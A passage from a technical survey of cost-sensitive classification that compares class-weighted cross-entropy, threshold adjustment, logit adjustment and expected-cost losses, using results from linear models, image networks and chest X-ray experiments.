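The result is the cross-entropy for an ill patient. The same sum for a healthy patient gives −log(1 − p). Cross-entropy is therefore the total cost of the model's decisions over every possible cost ratio, including ones no hospital would use. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* reaches a similar result by treating the costs as uncertain. Cross-entropy, squared error and the plain error rate are then all expected costs, under different assumptions about how likely each cost ratio is.

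Class weights change how much the loss emphasizes each threshold, but they do not remove the irrelevant thresholds. If one converts the weighted outputs back to risks with the inverse formula, a weight of w on the ill patients multiplies the emphasis on threshold t by w / (1 + (w − 1)t). For a weight of 19, this factor is 10 at a threshold of 5%, about 3 at 30% and 1.6 at 60%. The weighted loss thus puts more emphasis on thresholds near 5%, but it is still only a proxy for the cost of decisions, because separating a 10% risk from a 60% risk lowers the loss even though the hospital treats both groups.

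Weighted cross-entropy may still be a good proxy for expected cost. If the model gives probability z to the wrong class and the mistake costs c, the expected-cost loss is c × z and the weighted cross-entropy is −c × log(1 − z), which is never smaller. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* uses this inequality to argue that lowering the weighted cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on the expected cost. The paper calls this bound fairly tight, which is true for cases the model gets right. When z is 0.1, the weighted cross-entropy is 0.105c and the expected cost is 0.1c. When z is 0.99, they are 4.6c and 0.99c, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the weighted loss.

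Weighted cross-entropy is also easier to optimize for a linear model, because it is convex and has no false minima where training could get stuck. Expected cost does have them, so the researchers had to start their search from 100 random points and keep the best result.

### Evidence from linear models

*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* illustrates misspecification with two overlapping clouds of points with different shapes. The ideal boundary between them is a curve, but the model can fit only a straight line. As the cost ratio goes from one extreme to the other, the best line rotates by 90 degrees. Changing the threshold of an unweighted model shifts its line without rotating it, so it cannot produce most of these lines.

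The gain from changing the line's direction depended on the amount of data. With 10 training examples, none of the cost-sensitive methods could reliably find the best direction. With large samples, direct minimisation of expected cost approached the best line, but the unweighted model with an adjusted threshold came close to the same cost. It made more errors, but these were mostly low-cost ones.

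Cost-sensitive training also helped little on two small real datasets, with 306 and 748 records. On two larger ones, with 19,020 and 32,561 records, minimising expected cost directly gave visibly lower costs than adjusting the threshold. Weighted cross-entropy generally performed close to the direct method. According to the paper, heavy weights also make overfitting more likely when costly cases are few, because the fit then depends mainly on those cases.

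A test on 1,000 loans from a German bank took its costs from the loans themselves. The average profit per applicant was 3.0 marks with threshold adjustment, 19.8 with weighted cross-entropy and 21.2 with direct minimisation of expected cost. Both improvements over threshold adjustment were statistically significant in a sign test, which counts how often one method beats another but not by how much. The standard errors of the three averages were 18.1, 14.7 and 11.9 marks, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

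### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

A deep network often has enough capacity to fit every training label, even a wrong one. Each training image is then effectively its own group, and the share of positives in that group, q, is either 0 or 1. The formula for the weighted optimum, p = wq / (wq + 1 − q), gives 0 when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1, for any weight w. A network that reaches this optimum makes no training errors, so there are no false positives to trade against false negatives.

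The class weights could still affect how the network classifies new images, since many different boundaries fit the training data perfectly and the training process determines which one the network learns. That process is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

Let m be the log-odds that the network gives to the recorded class, so that m is positive if the network classifies the example correctly. The weighted cross-entropy of the example is w × log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to w × e^(−m) when m is large. Once m is positive for every training example, the network can reduce the total loss just by making all its log-odds larger. The loss never reaches a minimum, so the log-odds keep growing. If they grow by a common factor s, the loss of each example becomes

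w × e^(−sm) = e^(−sm + log w)

The weight adds a fixed amount, log w, to an exponent that keeps growing in size as s increases. Suppose a healthy patient has a weight of 1 and m = 1, and an ill patient has a weight of 100 and m = 1.1. At s = 10, the ill patient contributes 37 times as much loss as the healthy one. At s = 46, they contribute about the same, and at s = 100, the healthy patient contributes 220 times as much as the ill one.

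Late in training, therefore, almost all the loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, whatever their weights, and further training pushes the boundary away from them. If a straight line can separate the two classes, a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is the separating line as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this for the unweighted loss in 2018.

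Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights make no difference to the result because weighting an example is equivalent to duplicating it. The copies lie in the same place as the original, so they do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest examples.

The general proof comes from Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They show that after t steps, the difference between the direction of the classifier and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

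(log n + D + M) / (γ × log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest possible margin, and M limits how extreme the weights can be. D measures how much the weights differ from each example's influence on the maximum-margin boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they can affect the speed of convergence but not the end point. Training converges faster when examples near the boundary have larger weights.

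The logarithm in the formula makes convergence very slow. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Weights can therefore have a considerable effect in a network trained for a realistic time, even if they would have none in the limit.

The proof for linear classifiers also requires separable data. Xu and colleagues show that the class weights still determine part of the solution when no line can separate the classes. Their result for nonlinear networks is weaker, showing only that the smallest margin reaches the same value for any choice of class weights, and it covers only a restricted type of network without bias terms. Two networks with the same smallest margin could still make different predictions for new patients.

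### Experiments with images and text

Byrd and Lipton found the effect in experiments before this proof appeared. They trained a convolutional network, a common design for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images. They repeated the training with 17 weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256, each for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

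In the early epochs, networks with a high weight on dogs classified many more test images as dogs, but by the end of training the weight had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 weight settings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% for networks trained with the same class weights from different random starting points. The comparison favors the first figure, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each weight setting. Even so, weights that differed by a factor of up to 65,536 (256 × 256) hardly changed the labels.

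Byrd and Lipton themselves raise the objection that a clear photograph of a cat has almost no chance of showing a dog, so the ideal decision is the same for nearly any cost ratio. They therefore switched the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. About 5% of the images that looked like cats were now labelled "dog", so a dog weight above 19 should have led a weighted model to call every image a dog. The weights still had little effect, because the network had memorised the switched labels. This makes the result more relevant to medicine, where two patients with the same symptoms can have different outcomes.

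The weights took longer to fade in some networks than in others, and some needed up to 200 epochs before their test accuracy settled. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Engineers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights its answers took more than 100 epochs to settle. Many networks in use therefore probably stopped training before the weights faded. The X-ray networks of Caplin and colleagues show that large networks can keep nearly the full effect of the weights, since their outputs followed the weighted formula closely.

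Byrd and Lipton tested several common training methods for their influence on the weights:

| Training method | Effect of class weights after long training |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | None visible |
| L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters | Partly remains |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | None visible |
| Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network | Partly remains |
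| Discarding examples of one class instead of weighting | Clear effect |

The theory explains most of these results. Class weights fade because the parameters and the log-odds grow without bound. L2 regularisation prevents this growth and early stopping ends it, but dropout does neither. Discarding examples changes which points lie near the boundary, so it can move the boundary even in the limit. The result for batch normalisation is harder to explain, since these networks also had very large log-odds.

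Early stopping and L2 regularisation make the effect of class weights harder to predict. A weight of 19 gives an effective threshold of 0.05 only if the network reaches the weighted optimum. If training stops early, the threshold depends on the number of epochs, and if the network is regularised, it depends on the strength of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton raise, but do not answer, the question of how an engineer should choose these settings to get a particular effect from the weights.

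In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo and Truong (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with the same network design and seven weight ratios from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230, the networks at every ratio classified half of the test images as dogs, which is the correct share. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not.

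Another experiment compared logistic regression with a larger model, a neural network, on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents. Logistic regression cannot separate the crescents, and its boundary still depended on the class weights after 10,000 epochs. The neural network separated the crescents completely at every weight ratio.

When Vo and Truong made one class of photographs up to 16 times as common as the other, weighting did not correct the networks' bias towards the common class, and adding L2 regularisation did not help. On imbalanced crescent-shaped data, however, weighting improved both the neural network and the logistic regression. Whether the effect of weighting fades therefore depends on the data and the length of training as well as on capacity. Each photograph experiment used only three random starting points. In another experiment, on distinguishing animals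 from vehicles, every method ended at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, so it provides little evidence about weighting.

### A loss that keeps the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the shape of cross-entropy and not in the size of the network. For correctly classified examples, cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the log-odds grow. They replace this part of the loss with one that shrinks more slowly:

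loss = w / (m − (β − 1))^α when m ≥ β

Here m is the network's score for the recorded class, and α and β are constants the engineer chooses. Below β, the loss can be an ordinary loss such as a rescaled cross-entropy. When all the scores grow by a large factor s, the loss of each example is close to w / (sm)^α. The factor s^α is the same for every example, so it cancels in the ratio of any two losses, and the weights keep their influence however long training lasts. For a linear classifier on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the direction that minimises the sum of w / m^α, which gives larger margins to examples with larger weights.

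Margins can grow much more slowly than weights, however. Wang and colleagues analysed two clusters of points in a space with far more dimensions than examples. One class was τ times as common as the other in training, but the two were equally common in testing. For α = 1, the right weight for the rare class was about τ³, because in this setting a weight of w raises the margin only by a factor of about the cube root of w. A class that is ten times rarer therefore needs a weight of about 1,000. With a weight of about τ³, the test error approaches zero as the sample grows, whereas the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

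They then trained networks on images of 4,000 cats and 400 dogs and tested them on equal numbers of both. The table shows the average test accuracy over ten runs. Except in the last column, training continued after the network had classified every training image correctly.

| Loss | No weights | Weight of 10 | Weight of 10^1.5 ≈ 32 | Weight of 10, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% | 62.5% |
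| Slower-shrinking loss | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 63.4% |

Weights clearly improved the new loss but did not improve cross-entropy. With ordinary weights, the new loss was no better than unweighted cross-entropy. Early stopping brought weighted cross-entropy within a percentage point of the best results. On a second task, recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, weighted cross-entropy with early stopping reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the new loss with squared weights and no early stopping. Early stopping is a strong and simple alternative to the new loss. Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the new loss gives usable probabilities or leads to less harmful decisions when some errors are worse than others.

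### Logit adjustment

Another remedy is to change the scores of the classes and leave the weights out of the loss. A network that chooses among several classes first computes a score f_k, called a logit, for each class k. It then converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax formula, p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j). Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, propose two ways to correct the logits for class imbalance. If π_k is the share of class k in the training data, an engineer can train with ordinary cross-entropy and then choose the class with the largest

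f_k − τ log π_k

where τ is a constant, normally 1. Alternatively, the engineer can include the correction in the training loss and use the logits unchanged afterwards:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y + τ log π_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k + τ log π_k) ]

where y is the recorded class. This loss requires a larger margin for rare classes. If y is 100 times rarer than another class, then at τ = 1 the network must raise the logit of y by a further log 100 = 4.6 relative to that class to get the same contribution to the loss. Menon and colleagues warn against using both corrections together, because this would adjust for the class frequencies twice.

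The method also works for error costs that depend only on the true class. If c_k is the cost of missing class k, the best decision is the class with the largest c_k × p_k, which is also the class with the largest f_k + log c_k. For a cost ratio of 19 to 1, this adds log 19 = 2.94 to the logit for the disease. Making this correction after training is the same as moving the decision threshold to 0.05. To build it into the loss instead, the engineer replaces log π_k with −log c_k. Menon and colleagues mention the extension to unequal costs but leave it to later work.

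They also prove that class weights and logit adjustment belong to one family of losses, with weights δ_y / π_y and margins log(δ_k / δ_y), which all lead to the same ideal decisions for any positive numbers δ_k. Setting every δ_k to 1 gives ordinary class weights of 1 / π_y, and setting δ_k to π_k gives the logit-adjusted loss. With unlimited data and capacity, an engineer could use either. Differences between them come from limited data and the course of training.

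Menon and colleagues tested the method on four image collections with very uneven class sizes. The measure was balanced error, the average of the error rates for the individual classes, with τ = 1:

| Image collection | Ordinary training | Adjustment after training | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
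| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

Most of the improvement was available without retraining. On CIFAR-10, tuning τ further reduced the error after post-training adjustment to 19.1%, well below the error of the adjusted loss at τ = 1. A value other than 1 can help because large networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

Adjusting the logits inside the loss does not avoid the fading problem in theory. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study a loss with three settings for each class: a weight ω, an added term ι and a multiplier Δ. For two classes, it is

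loss = ω × log(1 + e^ι × e^(−Δm))

When m is large, this is close to ω × e^ι × e^(−Δm). The added term ι only multiplies the loss by a constant, as a class weight does, so its influence fades in the same way. The multiplier Δ keeps its influence because it scales m itself. Kini and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on separable data approaches a boundary whose distance from each class is inversely proportional to that class's multiplier. If the multiplier for ill patients is half that for healthy patients, the boundary is twice as far from the nearest ill patient as from the nearest healthy one.

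A small multiplier has the opposite effect at the start of training. When all the scores are zero, it acts like a small class weight, so the class it is meant to protect has less influence on training. Kini and colleagues therefore combine multipliers with added terms to counteract this early effect.

In the cat-and-dog comparison by Wang and colleagues, this combined loss reached 69.3% accuracy after extensive tuning, compared with 67.3% for a tuned version of their own loss and 66.9% for logit adjustment. Logit adjustment did well even though the networks already fitted all the training data, which suggests that it can still help long before the theoretical limit is reached. But the combined loss reached only 58.6% with settings near the range Kini and colleagues recommended. A hospital could not work out a suitable multiplier from a cost ratio of 19 to 1, so it would have to try several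 and compare the resulting costs on held-out patients.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the derivation of logit adjustment assumes that examples of each class look the same in training as in use. This assumption may fail when a rare class has only a few training examples. For instance, if the training data contains only ten cases of a disease, the next case may look quite different from them.

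*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compared logit adjustment with class-balanced resampling, both combined with the paper's own method of creating extra training images. On an uneven version of CIFAR-100, the accuracies were:

| Method | All classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced resampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
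| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 31.4% |

Using both corrects for class frequency twice. This raised accuracy on the rare classes by 5 points compared with logit adjustment alone, but lowered it on the common classes by 14.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class frequencies in the training data with the average probability that the trained network gives to each class, because training does not always reproduce those frequencies. This correction raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in all twelve existing combinations of method and image collection to which it was applied.

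## Weighted training compared with adjusting predictions afterwards

If a network had unlimited capacity, a hospital would get the same decisions by training it with class weights as by training it without them and lowering the decision threshold. In practice, any difference between the two methods must come from what a network learns from limited data in limited time. In a November 2025 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Autor and colleagues compared the methods to test what they call the aligned learning premise, the belief that training on the user's own objective gives the best results on that objective. In their experiments, networks trained without weights and adjusted afterwards usually did better, even when judged by the weighted loss.

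### Choosing a prediction and learning from the data

Autor and colleagues divide a classifier's work into learning, which separates images with different risks, and choosing, which turns each risk into an output. A network does not carry out these steps one after the other, but the division helps in analysing its outputs.

We can find out what a network has learned by grouping the test images by output and counting the share with pneumonia in each group. If 2% of all the images show pneumonia, a network whose groups have shares of 0.1% and 20% has learned more than one whose groups have shares of 1% and 5%. This is true even if the outputs are far too high, because they can be corrected later.

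Their main theorem concerns choosing. The utility-weighted loss adds up the ordinary loss for every possible prediction a, each multiplied by its utility u(a, y) for the true class y. With cross-entropy, it is

loss = −Σ_a u(a, y) log p_a

For a group of images in which class y has frequency q_y, the expected utility of predicting a is U_a = Σ_y q_y u(a, y), and the expected loss is −Σ_a U_a log p_a. This has the same form as the expected loss under class weights, so the best output is

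p_a = U_a / Σ_b U_b

and the class with the highest output is also the one with the highest expected utility. The theorem holds for any strictly proper loss, provided that no utility is negative and every true class has at least one prediction with a positive utility. Class weights are the special case in which only correct predictions have any utility.

Suppose a patient has a 3% risk of pneumonia, and the utilities are 99 for detecting pneumonia, 1 for correctly clearing a patient and 0 for either error. The expected utility is 2.97 for predicting pneumonia and 0.97 for clearing the patient, so the output for pneumonia is 2.97 / 3.94 = 0.75. Adding 10 to all four utilities would not change any decision, but it would lower this output to 0.54. The utility-weighted loss therefore depends on a baseline that has no practical meaning.

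### The value of learning under 99:1 weights

The theorem shows that weights lead to the right choice once the risks are known. Autor and colleagues argue that the same weights can make training worse at finding the risks. Let L(q) be the lowest expected weighted loss for a group of images with risk q. With weights w₁ for pneumonia and w₀ for healthy images, and p as the best output, its slope is

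dL/dq = −w₁ log p + w₀ log(1 − p)

The paper uses this slope as a measure of the marginal value of learning. Scaling the 99:1 weights to average 1 makes them comparable with ordinary cross-entropy and gives 1.98 and 0.02. At a risk of 10%, the slope is 2.20 for ordinary cross-entropy and 0.12 with the weights. At 90%, the slopes are −2.20 and −0.13. The weighted output is already 0.92 at a risk of 10% and 0.999 at 90%, so a better estimate of the risk hardly changes the output or the loss.

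The slope is an imperfect measure, however. For ordinary cross-entropy it is zero at a risk of 50%, although there is plenty left to learn about such a group. Learning splits a group into parts with higher and lower risks, so its value is the amount by which the split lowers the average loss. The table gives this amount for three groups, each split into equal halves:

| Risk in the group | Risks after the split | Fall in ordinary cross-entropy | Fall in weighted cross-entropy |
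|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% and 70% | 0.0823 | 0.0034 |
| 10% | 5% and 15% | 0.0145 | 0.0029 |
| 1% | 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

The weights remove 96% of the gain from splitting the 50% group and 80% of the gain at 10%, but slightly increase the gain at 1%. This agrees with the claim that the value of learning is small over most of the range, but the lost gain is mostly from distinctions that a hospital with a cost ratio of 99 to 1 does not need. Its treatment threshold is 1%, so it treats everybody in the 50% and 10% groups whether or not they are split, and only splitting the 1% group changes a decision. Weighted training could still do worse than adjusting predictions afterwards if image features learned from the easier distinctions also helped with the harder ones near 1%, but the slope does not show whether they do.

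*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves a general version of the argument. In its model, training produces the risk estimates that minimise the expected loss plus a cost of learning, which represents limited data, capacity and training time. Suppose that weights lower the gain from every possible split, and that one of the two networks, weighted or unweighted, always gives estimates at least as informative as the other's. Then the estimates from weighted training are less spread out around the same average, and no user does better with them, whatever their error costs.

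Gans also proves that weighted cross-entropy meets the condition on splits only if neither weight is greater than 1. By the same formula, weights of 99 and 1 raise the gain from every split. The theorem therefore does not cover the most common way of writing the weights, and in this model such weights could increase learning.

Autor and colleagues argue that larger weights would not help, because an engineer would have to offset them with smaller training steps. This is plausible for their X-ray networks, which they trained with Adam. Adam is a version of gradient descent that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the loss by a constant has almost no effect. But if only the relative size of the gains matters, a condition that depends on the scale of the weights cannot show which method is better.

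Gans sees one good reason to build costs into training. The theorem assumes that users apply the right threshold without effort. If doctors find it hard to work with probabilities, a system whose outputs already include the costs may lead to better decisions, even though those outputs contain less information.

### Experiments with X-rays and photographs

For the medical experiments, Autor and colleagues used the 91,324 images in the public chest X-ray collection that have a single label, counting "no finding" as a label. They trained a 121-layer network to choose among all the labels, which is harder than separating pneumonia from everything else. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. In four experiments, they weighted one disease 99 times as heavily as every other class. In a fifth, they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency.

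They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. They put the 99:1 weight on the most difficult class (cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100) because the network already recognised the other classes almost perfectly.

Weighted training used weighted cross-entropy and predicted the class with the highest output. For post-training adjustment, Autor and colleagues trained with plain cross-entropy, multiplied each predicted probability by its class weight and rescaled the results. They ran each method five times and measured two things on the test images. One was the weighted loss. The other was classification utility, for which each correct prediction earns the weight of its class and each wrong one earns nothing. The table shows the averages, with the share of the disease in the X-ray training data in brackets:

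| Class with the extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (0.3%) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart (1.2%) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung (2.4%) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration, a shadow in the lung (10.5%) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
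| Inverse class frequency (X-rays) | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting predictions after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every comparison. In every comparison except infiltration, its worst run was better than the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, its loss was lower in every run and at all 40 epochs, so the result does not depend on when training stopped.

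The gains in utility were much smaller. For cats, a 27% lower loss raised utility by only 0.001, partly because both methods were already close to the maximum of 1. Utility changes only when a different class gets the highest output, whereas the loss changes whenever the probabilities do. A hospital that acts on the predicted class would have gained something for pneumonia and pneumothorax but nothing for cardiomegaly and infiltration.

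The pneumonia result also rests on few patients. Only about 55 of the roughly 18,300 test images (0.3%) are pneumonia cases, and with a weight of 99 they account for almost a quarter of the available utility. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that utility depends heavily on individual cases of a rare class. Results across the five runs ranged from 0.284 to 0.296 with weighted training and from 0.296 to 0.318 with adjustment afterwards.

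For each run, they also reported the network's best value on the test images at any point in training. A hospital could not do this, because it would have to choose when to stop training before seeing the test results. Choosing the best of 40 noisy values makes both methods look better than they are. This matters little for the pneumonia loss, where the curves stay separate throughout training, but it makes the small differences in utility harder to trust.

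A lower weighted loss does not prove that the network learned more either, because the loss also rises when outputs are too confident, as those of single deep networks often are. Recalibrating both networks on held-out images before comparing them would have removed this effect, but Autor and colleagues corrected only for the known class weights.

The ratio of 99 to 1 is extreme as a measure of harm. *Roy Models*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2026), reports an estimate by the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu from 4.7 million chest X-rays from American veterans' hospitals. On average, the radiologists acted as if a missed pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and for most of them the ratio was between 5.6 and 7.9. A ratio of 6.7 gives a threshold of 13%, compared with 1% in the experiments. Autor and colleagues did not test such moderate ratios.

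The problem may also be smaller with two classes. In earlier work on separating pneumonia from no pneumonia, Caplin, Martin and Marx found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant but small in practice. Autor and colleagues infer that weights do more harm as the task becomes more complex.

They tested only class weights. They did not train a network on an expected-cost loss, or on a utility table with a separate entry for each kind of mistake, although their theorem allows for such a table. They also did not test loss-calibrated Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible network parameters and use the utility function when fitting that range. The results are therefore evidence against 99:1 class weights, but provide little evidence about other utility-based objectives.

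### Effective sample size and noisy training

A simpler explanation for the results is that heavy weights waste data. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is the number of equally weighted observations that would give an average of the same precision. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and each of them has a weight of 99. The weights add up to 990 + 990 = 1,980 and their squares to 98,010 + 990 = 99,000, so n_eff is 1,980² / 99,000, or about 40. At the radiologists' ratio of 6.7 it would be about 780. In the pneumonia experiment, the weights reduced about 63,900 training images to an effective sample of about 3,500.

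These figures exaggerate the loss of information, because an unweighted network is also trained on only 10 ill patients. If a model gives all 1,000 patients the same output, the weights do no harm, because the inverse formula exactly recovers the observed share of 1%. The weights add noise when patients with different risks share the same parameters, as they do in a regression or a neural network. In a correctly specified logistic regression, for example, plain cross-entropy gives the most precise estimates in large samples, and class weights make them less precise.

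Effective sample size only partly explains the pattern across diseases. Infiltration has the largest effective sample, about 7,900, and the smallest improvement in loss, 1.4%. But among the other three diseases, a smaller effective sample does not consistently go with a larger improvement. Cardiomegaly has the smallest effective sample, about 2,600, yet it improved by 4.5%, less than pneumonia's 7%.

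Autor and colleagues discuss a related explanation based on the Gauss–Markov theorem, which implies that an unweighted regression is more precise than a weighted one when all observations are equally noisy. They object that if this were the reason, unweighted training should do better even without correction afterwards, and it does not. In the pneumonia experiment, the unweighted network's raw outputs had a clearly higher weighted loss than the weighted network's.

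This objection is weak. The raw outputs from unweighted training estimate the risk of pneumonia, but the weighted loss is lowest at a much higher number, so even precise estimates score badly until someone converts them. If weights merely make training less precise, unweighted training should do worse before the conversion and better after it, which is what Autor and colleagues found. They say in their appendix that the raw comparison mixes up the form of the predictions with the information they contain.

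Training in small batches may have added more noise. The network updated its parameters after every batch of 16 images, and at a frequency of 0.3%, only about one batch in 21 contains a case of pneumonia. In such a batch, the pneumonia image has 99 of the 114 units of weight, or 87%. Training therefore consists of many small steps and an occasional large one based mostly on one image. Larger batches would make the steps more even, but Autor and colleagues did not vary the batch size. Their experiments do not show whether weighted training did worse because of the shape of the loss, the smaller effective sample or the uneven steps.

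### Evidence from other models

Two papers from 2026 compare weighted and unweighted training in other settings. *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2026) studies decision trees of limited depth in theory and in simulations. The theory assumes unlimited data, so effective sample size cannot explain any difference in its results.

They first proved that weights make little difference when the risk depends on one measurement and rises steadily with it. Weighted and unweighted trees then split the patients at different points but offer the same trade-off between precision (the share of flagged patients who are ill) and recall (the share of ill patients flagged). However, a tree with few branches reaches only a few points on this trade-off curve, and the weights affect which ones.

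The result changed in simulations where a measurement had a narrow peak of high risk in a region where the risk was otherwise close to zero, as with a disease that strikes only patients within a small range of some blood value. A weighted tree with four levels of branching found the peak, while an unweighted tree of the same depth usually missed it. When the peak was very narrow, the weighted tree detected it at every position tested, but the unweighted tree detected it only at two positions next to the ends of the range. The weights probably helped because they made the few patients in the peak a larger share of the total, so separating them improved the tree's fit more. Adjusting the threshold afterwards cannot recover a peak that the tree has missed.

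Sakho and colleagues saw the same contrast on real data. In a set of 284,315 credit-card payments, of which 0.2% were fraudulent, weights improved random forests whose trees had only two levels. With fully grown trees, weights made almost no difference on any of the four datasets. The study shows that weights can improve the ranking of cases, as measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, but it doesn't show how much money a bank would save.

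Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tested costs that differ from example to example. In their data on high blood pressure, for instance, a mistake costs more the further the patient's true reading is from the diagnostic limit of 130. For comments that may be toxic and photographs of turkeys that may be injured, the cost depends on how strongly human raters agreed. For photographs of wild and cultivated plants, it comes from an AI model's confidence rating. They measured the cost of a classifier's mistakes as a share of the cost of getting every example wrong, averaged over ten runs:

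| Task | Plain cross-entropy | Cross-entropy weighted by cost | Cost-based threshold after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76% | 1.79% | 1.77% |
| High blood pressure | 14.83% | 14.46% | 15.29% |
| Injured turkeys | 4.16% | 3.55% | 3.67% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | 10.39% | 11.08% | 10.38% |

Weighting did better than the adjusted threshold on two tasks and worse on the other two, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. For the two sets of photographs, these figures come from networks in which only the last layer was trainable. Weighting raised the cost on the plant photographs in that setup, but when Kang and Mussmann trained the whole network, it lowered the cost from 9.34% to 8.77%. They suggest that weights help when the input can be used to tell which mistakes will have a high cost. In artificial data built to have this property, weighting reduced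 the cost from 0.50% to 0.40%.

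## Loss functions that use a full table of error costs

Several losses use every entry of the cost matrix instead of one weight per class. The simplest is the expected-cost loss. Let y be 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let f be the network's output. The loss for one patient is

loss = y × (1 − f) × c_FN + (1 − y) × f × c_FP

This is the average cost if the hospital treats the patient with probability f.

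### Why the expected-cost loss teaches decisions

For patients with a true risk of q, the average loss is q(1 − f)c_FN + (1 − q)f c_FP, which is a straight line in f. With a risk of 0.1 and costs of 19 and 1, it equals

1.9 × (1 − f) + 0.9 × f = 1.9 − f

The best output is therefore f = 1, which gives a loss of 0.9, the expected cost of treatment. At a risk of 0.04, the average loss is 0.76 + 0.2f, so the best output is f = 0. The best output switches from 0 to 1 at a risk of 0.05, the threshold t for this cost ratio.

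A model that minimises this loss learns decisions rather than probabilities. Patients with risks of 10% and 90% both get an output of 1. If the hospital later decides that a missed case is only 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 0.2 and the patient with a 10% risk should go untreated. The outputs don't distinguish the two patients, so the hospital has to train the model again.

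The expected-cost loss is also hard to minimise. Most networks compute f from a raw score z with the sigmoid function, f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For an ill patient, the slope of the expected-cost loss with respect to z is −c_FN × f(1 − f), which is f times the slope of weighted cross-entropy with a weight of c_FN, −c_FN × (1 − f). With a cost of 19, the two slopes are −4.75 and −9.5 at an output of 0.5, and −0.19 and −18.8 at an output of 0.01. The expected-cost loss therefore barely corrects a network that gives an ill patient a very low probability of illness, although this is the mistake with the highest cost.

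In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression for a bank with the expected-cost loss. Investigating a payment costs a fixed sum, and missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment. On simulated data, they found that the loss can have several equally low minima and is nearly flat around them, so very different models have almost the same cost. They started training from the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression and added a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients. The penalty gives the flat regions a slope but does not guarantee a single minimum.

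Höppner and colleagues then compare each output with the threshold from the cost matrix, which is 0.01 for a €1,000 payment if an investigation costs €10. This comparison is correct for ordinary logistic regression, but for a model trained on expected cost it can count the costs twice, because the outputs already include them. The error is harmless if all outputs are close to 0 or 1, but an output of 0.3 would lead to an investigation even though it favours letting the payment through. A benchmark on nine datasets, described later, tests how much money such models save.

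### A loss without vanishing gradients

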